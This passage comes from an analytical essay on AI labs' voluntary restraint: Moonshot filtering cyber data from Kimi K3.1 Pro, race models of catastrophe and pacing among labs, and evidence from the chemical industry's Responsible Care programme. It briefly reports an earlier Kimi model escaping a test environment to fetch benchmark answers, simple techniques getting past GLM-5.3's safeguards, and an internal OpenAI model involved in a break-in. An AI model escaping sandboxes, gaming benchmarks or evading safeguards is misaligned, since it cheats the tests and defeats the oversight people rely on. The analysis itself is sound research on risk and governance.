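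The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points on K3, and removing the data took away 9.5 of those, about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. An attacker can also try more than three times. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, six attempts would raise the success rate from 81 to about 96 percent, more than the unfiltered version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so the true gain would be smaller, but extra attempts could plausibly make up for much of the missing data.

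The cut looks more useful when compared with what was already available. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten it by almost five points, giving attackers a better downloadable tool than they had before. The released Kimi scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot removed most of the marginal risk of its release, at least on this test. The two models may solve different tasks, though, so an attacker with both could still do more than an attacker with only one.

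Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was another alternative. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is lenient, because an equally capable model without a closed model's safeguards still adds risk. The limit also rises whenever a closed model improves. But Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread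 gradually.

Moonshot had reasons besides caution to hold back. Its previous model had drawn scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot probably planned the filtering before the proposal appeared, but it may have expected such controls.

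All these scores come from Moonshot's own test, but outsiders have also tested the older K3. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the joint British and American assessment in July gave it 32.2 percent on a different exploit test, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. If K3.1 Pro's in-house score is a fair guide, the filtered model closed much of that gap in about three months.

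Nobody has publicly linked an attack to K3.1 Pro, but its weights have been available for only a month. Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model. This is mildly reassuring, although investigators often cannot tell which model, if any, wrote the code they find.

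### How the cases compare

| Decision | Who else could supply it | Wait for a substitute | Public evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Project Maven, 2018 | Defence start-ups, Microsoft, Amazon | None apparent | Use in air strikes; effect on civilians unknown |
| OpenAI delays GPT-2, 2019 | Groups with about $50,000 of computing | 6 months | Very little |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit facial recognition, 2020 | Clearview and older specialists | None | Wrongful arrests; privacy |
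| OpenAI limits DALL-E 2, 2022 | A start-up with about $600,000 of computing | 4½ months | Thousands of illegal images |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, 2026 | xAI, OpenAI | A day for a contract; unknown for the two refused uses | None |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | DeepSeek, Z.ai | None, up to DeepSeek's level | None so far |

A firm gained time only when it held back something no rival was selling yet. GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 were new, and copying them took a few months and a modest amount of money. Clearview was already selling to the police when Amazon stopped, so Amazon's decision delayed nobody for long. Six decisions are too few to estimate how long a typical delay lasts, and a computing budget large enough to copy GPT-2 or DALL-E 2 would be too small to copy a leading model today.

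The length of the delay is also a poor guide to how much harm a firm prevented. OpenAI gained more time with GPT-2 than with DALL-E 2, but the misuse it feared from GPT-2 hardly appeared. Image generators caused serious harm, but mostly through a product that OpenAI didn't control and whose safeguards could be removed. Substitutes with weaker limits, such as Stable Diffusion and Clearview, are a reason to expect k above 1 when the next supplier markets itself as less restrictive.

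Moonshot kept offering a strong product and removed only part of one skill, so programmers had little reason to switch to a less careful rival. The drawback is that most of the skill remained.

These cases probably make replacement look more certain than it is. They are famous because a company announced that it was holding back and somebody else then visibly supplied the product. An announcement can also attract imitators, who learn from it that the product works and that people want it. If a lab quietly drops a feature and no rival ever builds it, there is no news story. Even with GPT-2, most of the groups that told OpenAI they had replicated it are missing from the public story because they didn't publish their copies.

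Outsiders rarely learn when a company quietly holds back a technology. They know of one case only because Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said on stage at a conference in 2011 that the company had built facial recognition that could identify people from a photo and had decided to withhold it. A Russian app, FindFace, offered something similar for one social network in 2016, and Clearview started up the following year. Google's decision may not explain the five-year gap, because the technology also became much better and cheaper in that time. But the gap is about ten times as long as the delay for GPT-2.

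## Do rival labs slow down or speed up when one lab slows?

A lab can hold back a product without slowing its research, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The replacement formula covers that case, in which customers do the harm. A lab that slows its research usually fears a different harm, such as losing control of a very capable AI, which would hurt everybody whichever lab caused it. The effect of slowing down then depends on how fast the other labs keep developing AI.

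The usual objection to slowing alone, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states it, is that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. In several recent models of the race built by economists, rivals' responses range from continuing at full speed to stopping as well.

### More racers, less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team has an enmity level, e, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

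Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but is more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The two effects balance when s = μ/(e·n), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(e·n)

If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. A team that drops out of a three-team race lowers the risk by 17 percentage points, because each remaining team is more likely to win and so has more to lose by being careless. A team that stays in the race and takes extra care may reduce the risk by less, because care lowers its score and so its chance of winning, and only the winner's safety affects the risk.

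Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

### Three labs that share a catastrophe

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be, while labs in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* choose how fast to go. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

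Delay can reduce the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower lab knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there, which adds risk. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

The labs hurry partly because only one of them will win a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes early is more likely to win it. If one lab finishes a year ahead of the other two, which finish together, it wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. The labs also hurry because each counts only its own losses, even though a catastrophe at any lab would destroy all three businesses. If one lab's haste puts $100 million of expected value at risk in each business, that lab ignores $200 million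 of the $300 million at risk.

Gan asks how much good a month of delay must do before a lab will accept it. A lab that finishes a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected value by waiting and another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. By waiting alone, it improves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by only a third as much as if all three labs waited. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise that chance by about 8.3 percent of its current level, which is three times 2.75. For N labs, this hurdle is

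N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here r is the loss from waiting a month (0.25 percent), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). Under a common rule, no lab falls behind another and all get the full reduction in danger, so they would accept a one-month delay for a safety improvement of just 0.25 percent.

Gan calculates that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximises their joint profits, they would cut research to 0.06 percent, take 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. Gan also calculates what happens if only one lab cuts its research.

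| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the full gain from one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls by 18 points, which is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only about 4 of those points, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if they had stayed at 50 percent. The rest comes from the lab's own restraint. One lab achieves much less than a common rule because the other two labs cause two-thirds of the danger.

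Still, a fall from 75 to 57 percent contradicts the claim that the world would be no safer. The first half of the objection holds up better. The chance that the lab that almost stops will win the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. By Gan's payoff formula, that lab ends up about a fifth worse off, even after counting its better chance of surviving. A lab that cares only about its own business would not make this choice, even under a voluntary accord that leaves speed to each lab, like the one the White House announced in September.

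### When rivals speed up instead

Whether the rivals slow down depends on how much winning is worth. When one of three labs drops out of contention, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from one in three to nearly one in two. The contest between them is closer, so a month's lead shifts the odds by more, which gives each a reason to speed up. But each also expects to gain more if nothing goes wrong, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful.

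For a small slowdown by one of N equal labs, Gan shows that the others slow down if

prize / value each lab keeps even if it loses > N(N − 2)

When one lab slows slightly, its rivals speed up if the ratio of the prize's value to the value of the business each lab keeps anyway is below a threshold. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so a small slowdown is more likely to backfire in a crowded industry. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly 3, so a small slowdown in a three-lab race has no effect on rivals. If one of the three labs withdraws completely, the same payoffs give a threshold of only 1, so the other two would speed up only if the prize were worth less than the business each keeps anyway.

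Nobody has measured this ratio, and most of the other inputs are assumptions too. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50 percent on research and then set κ to produce that figure, so the model is not evidence of how hard real labs are racing.

Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent. A common rule then lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69. If one lab almost stopped and its rivals kept their speed, the risk would fall to about 18.5 percent. At a full-speed risk below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50 percent speed, because the danger is too small to stop them from going faster. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates are not conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

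More productive safety research can also make rivals speed up. Under the LessWrong proposal for a three-month halt, the lab would move its staff to safety research and might share what they learn. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive at every lab, racing labs speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Sharing the findings would still make everyone safer, but by less than if rivals kept the same pace.

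### When rivals copy the leader

The three labs in Gan's model don't learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, instead assumes that the follower copies much of its progress from the leader. The follower starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy and slows down, even if it doesn't want to.

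Let u be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace, and its own research continues at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is its original lag multiplied by

(1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u

With u = 4, this factor is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up. Gan also gets 12 months in the full model, where research speeds up over time.

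A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause. That is much better than the lone lab's result, but it depends on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one completes its takeoff. If the follower must also complete its own takeoff, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

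In Gan's baseline, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it keeps just under 1 percent of its computing power in research instead of stopping completely. But its lead still shrinks, so it would have less time to react if it later decided to stop.

### Why a leader might wait for its rival

The labs in Gan's three-lab model choose a speed once and keep to it, but real labs can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents what safety researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but when that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time.

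A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, as its rival's rises. Racing means always going at full speed. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold once the firms have reached it. The firms' behaviour depends on the hazard of racing, a single rate that summarises how quickly a race would lead to disaster.

| Hazard of racing | Stable outcome | Reason |
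|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Both firms earn more if both race than if both pace |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but a firm does best to race against a rival that always races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; permanent racing is unstable | A leader gains by slowing briefly, even against a rival that always races |

The middle row differs from the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor's best choice is to race, even if the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example in *Against racing to AGI*: two actors get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model for states, arguing that a country can influence whether its opponent races. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, firms can also end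 up pacing if each expects the other to do so.

In this model, only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger, so the leader can remove all the risk by slowing to the threshold's speed, at least until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from the middle region, the leader starts level with the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The leader slows down, and the rival keeps racing until it draws level with it.

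If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its total payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received if it had never slowed. If the rival instead settles at the safe speed, the leader's payoff is about 0.370, a gain of 7 percent. With these numbers, which Fudenberg and Koh chose only as an illustration, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will join it. With different numbers, the required chance could be much higher.

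The rival at first keeps going at full speed in both versions of the example, so in this model observers can't tell whether restraint has failed until the rival catches up. If Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down and a competitor didn't, observers might conclude too early that the restraint had failed.

A leader far above the threshold does not wait, because safety research would take too long to catch up. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, when firms are more patient, and when the danger is greater. Firms are therefore least likely to restrain themselves when they think the risk is small.

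### Hidden models

In the examples so far, each firm can see what the other has built. Real labs can't always do this. For example, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it, and let each firm see only its rival's deployed models. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices.

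Joint pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low, can survive any delay if the hazard is high enough, and survives only short delays in between. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers match the earlier example, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. A firm has more to gain from cheating when the danger is only moderate, so even a little secrecy can end the cooperation.

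Withholding products can therefore make it harder to hold back research. A lab that builds a stronger model, uses it only internally and tells nobody lengthens the delay, even if it withheld the model out of caution. It could avoid this by disclosing what it has built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a lab's internal progress, such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models. However, they assume that an undeployed model earns no money and does no harm, whereas OpenAI's internal model had already been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

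More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took roughly this position in January 2026.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because the first firm to stop knows the other will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster. But when news travels faster, a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, the race continues. The outcome also depends on trust. When each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

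### A race between people

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

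From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner could then lose everything in a "setback". The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. Even so, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, the same as in the 60 percent group. In the 10 percent group, they chose it 64 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported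 neither prediction.

In a further search for patterns across 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, depending on the statistical model (a log-odds increase of 0.61 to 0.86). A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. This is some evidence that people return restraint.

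These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because Fernández Domingos and Han ran this analysis only after their predictions had failed. Their preplanned analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. For a player who had just chosen Safe, it puts the rise in log-odds at only 0.28, which is less than half the comparable figure and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The rivals' moves also weren't randomly assigned, so something earlier in the game may explain both players' choices.

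The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. In the simpler models, players who were further behind chose Unsafe slightly less often, if anything.

A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests how people react to a competitor who cuts corners, but not to one whose carelessness could destroy them too. Players also had much less at stake than a company's board does (a few pounds) and less time for each decision (two minutes).

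### Where the models disagree

The models differ most about who causes the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes only from the most advanced firm. A second-place lab that slows down doesn't reduce the current risk, and it makes the leader less willing to wait. In Gan's three-lab model, each lab's research adds to the danger, so a lab reduces it by slowing down even if it isn't in the lead. The first assumption seems to fit the fear that humans will lose control of the most capable system, while the second fits an accident that could happen at any of several labs.

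How much rivals depend on the leader is also disputed. A pause by the leader slows everyone if rivals copy most of their progress from it, but slows only the leader if they make their own discoveries. The gap between open-weight and closed models fits either explanation. A better test would be whether that gap closes more slowly after a leading lab actually stops its research, which none has yet done.

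The value of openness is disputed too. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams who know each other's skill are usually more dangerous than teams who know nothing, because two teams that discover they are almost level will cut back on safety to get ahead. In an early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) compare races in which teams know everyone's skill with races in which they know only their own. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous when a tiny lead guarantees victory, but often safer when luck also plays a part, because teams that are far apart compete less hard. Fudenberg and Koh favour openness for a different reason. Firms in their model can respond to what they see, so a rival can reward a firm that slows down by showing restraint too. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot respond to each other's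 caution, because they choose their safety levels only once.

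## Did Responsible Care make chemical companies cleaner or safer?

The models of racing labs rest on assumptions about how firms respond to one another, whereas chemical companies have a long record of actual behaviour. Their voluntary safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, began in the mid-1980s, and Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. Most of the research covers the United States, where the industry's trade association adopted the programme in October 1989. Although members committed themselves as a group, the programme shows how much, if anything, a careful firm gains when outsiders judge it together with careless ones.

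### What the members promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share prices of Union Carbide and other chemical companies fell, according to Lenox. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

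A careful company might not gain much by publishing its own safety record. Lenox argues that outsiders can learn little from one firm's figures without its competitors' figures to compare them with, and that activists may even target the firm that publishes because it is the only one they can examine.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They signed up to ten principles and six codes listing more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely, protecting workers, transporting chemicals, dealing with customers and talking to neighbours.

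The codes specified the procedures companies should have, but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement with a programme to use less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, which no outside auditor had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. Until 1996 even the board didn't know which companies were behind. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant who added up the results had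 seen each member's progress.

Such a programme invites adverse selection and moral hazard. Moral hazard means taking less care once someone else bears part of the consequences. After an accident, for example, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Defenders of self-regulation replied that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how could get members to keep their commitments without formal penalties.

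### Did dirtier companies join, and did they improve?

King and Lenox tested both views in 2000, using the reports of toxic releases that factories had to file. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant.

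Big plants usually release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level, then averaged the scores of each firm's plants.

In 1990 the members were, on average, larger and better known than other chemical firms, and more of their business was in chemicals. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in dirtier branches. This doesn't prove that polluters joined to hide, since firms already in the association were enrolled in the programme automatically. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide better evidence because they knew what they were joining, and they too were dirtier than the firms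 that stayed out.

King and Lenox first compared members with non-members of similar size, visibility, focus on chemicals and past pollution. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but modest, about a ninth of the typical year-to-year variation in a firm's improvement.

Members might still have differed from nonmembers in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as the age of their equipment. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any difference that stays constant. The gap was then no longer significant. But this test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

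A longer comparison avoids that problem by starting in 1987, before the programme existed. After 1990, the yearly rate at which firms reduced toxic releases rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The difference remained significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself. When they looked at individual plants, members' plants sped up their reductions noticeably, but by less than other plants.

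King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by turning critics' attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing the two groups makes the programme look less effective than it was. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

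The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members clean up faster than their competitors, but weaker evidence that membership made them worse.

### A better correction for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

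Their method uses instruments, factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't directly affect the outcome at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership also covers its Louisiana plant, even though that plant faced no local pressure. If many such plants become cleaner, membership is probably the reason.

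This reasoning would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that such sharing is negligible, and their statistical checks didn't contradict the assumption. For firms with only one plant, they had to rely on other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before 1989. Those are less convincing, because old members may differ from other firms in lasting ways.

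Before the correction, membership was associated with more than 20 percent higher pollution per employee. After it, the estimated increase was about 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. So most of the apparent harm came from dirtier firms being members in the first place. In some versions of the analysis, which looked at particular groups of years, membership raised air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. That would cancel more than a year of progress, since the average plant was cutting its pollution per employee by about 6 percent a year.

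The final version of the study, published in 2013, reports a larger effect. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 percent. Plants in this sample cut their pollution by an average of 4 percent a year, so the increase amounts to about four years of reductions.

The estimate tripled between two versions of the same study, which shows that it is sensitive to the choice of data and method, so the 15.9 percent shouldn't be relied on too heavily. In both versions, membership did not reduce pollution on average. Even the most favourable end of the working paper's range is a cut of only 2 percent.

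In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for differences between plants. The dirtiest members seem to have improved somewhat, possibly because they had the most to learn from the others, while pollution was more likely to rise at cleaner plants. They estimated that if 884 non-member plants had joined in 1999, pollution per employee would have clearly risen at 377 of them and clearly fallen at 17.

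The programme could have made a clean plant worse if the company relied on the label instead of making further effort. Regulators may also have inspected members less. The study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

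Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But members' plants were also larger, and a firm that knows its work is dangerous may be keener to join a safety programme. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a factor that affected membership but had little to do with explosions or falls. Firms that released mostly chemicals the law already required them to cut were more likely to join, because the programme's pollution code cost them little extra.

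The correction reversed the result. The table gives their estimates for the plants that belonged to members.

| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Estimated without the programme | Estimated with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents in chemical processes or involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

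On these figures, the programme prevented 69 percent of serious accidents, which is probably too high. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet the model predicts that without the programme they would have been more common than all serious accidents. This impossible result arose because the researchers estimated each row separately, and it shows how rough the "without" column is. The first two differences are also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the weakest of the usual thresholds.

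Another method, matching, compares members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so this implies that they would have had 2.25 without the programme, which prevented a little under 30 percent of serious accidents. At an average of $26 million in property damage per accident, this smaller reduction would still save about $180 million a year across roughly 1,000 plants. But matching can only account for differences between plants that researchers can observe.

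The evidence for a safety benefit is therefore promising, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme was only public relations. But it comes from one research team and a few hundred accidents.

### Why might members prevent accidents but not pollution?

Both results can be true, because accidents cost a chemical company more than routine pollution does. An explosion can destroy equipment, stop production, and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Many of the chemicals in the pollution reports were unregulated, so companies often saved no money by releasing less of them.

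Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that closer attention from senior managers can make a plant safer, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones in danger. Responsible Care was quite good at getting senior managers' attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading firms put pressure on the others at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat the waste, which takes money as well as attention.

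Plant managers may also have taken the safety code more seriously than the pollution code, because companies created the programme in response to Bhopal.

Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized companies that fits this pattern. Some managers said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But nearly all the companies had involved more employees in community relations, and all 16 had begun auditing the firms that transported their chemicals. Neighbours and business partners could see these changes more easily than what happened inside the plant.

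AI labs have similar incentives. A lab that promises to protect customers' data has a strong commercial reason to do it, because a leak would drive customers away. It has less commercial reason to keep a promise to make its model less useful to fraudsters, because the victims are mostly strangers who may never learn which model the fraudster used. A shared code without outside checks is therefore more likely to improve how labs protect data than how they prevent fraud.

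### Other industries had tougher codes

According to Lenox, free riders outside Responsible Care were mostly small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and the public would hardly have noticed their absence. Members that took the label without the effort, whom Lenox calls "laggards", were a bigger threat to its value. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the programme, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if the minority of free riders are forced to comply too.

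Trade associations differed a lot in how much they demanded of their members. Nash compares four of their codes as they stood around 2000. The textile makers' code was optional and had no verification system, and about a third of the association's members took part. Responsible Care was compulsory for members of the chemical association, but outside review was optional. From 2000 the chemical association ranked members on parts of their performance and shared the ranking among them, so poor performers risked embarrassment in front of their peers. The forestry association also made outside verification optional, but it was prepared to expel members that didn't comply with its code.

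The chemical distributors had the strictest checks. Their association required audits by an outside company and expelled nine firms that refused an on-site review. It did so partly because its members' suppliers demanded strict checks. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on their distributors, and a manufacturer could stop doing business with a careless one. Many distributors preferred one common audit to a separate inspection by every supplier.

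If easy membership attracts polluters, adverse selection should have been worse in the textile and chemical codes than in the distributors' code. But in 2002 Nash was still calling for studies of whether codes with stronger monitoring and penalties produced better results.

King and Lenox cite American nuclear power as a case where self-regulation seems to have worked. The industry's safety institute inspected plants and could report its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the penalties may not have been the only reason for its success.

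### What changed when auditors arrived?

The chemical association was already changing the programme when the Duke Chronicle reported on King and Lenox's results in October 2002. Its spokesman, Terry Yosie, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He also noted that the World Summit on Sustainable Development had praised Responsible Care, but that praise is weak evidence about members' emissions.

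Responsible Care began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007. Auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants, and corrected for firms' choice to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

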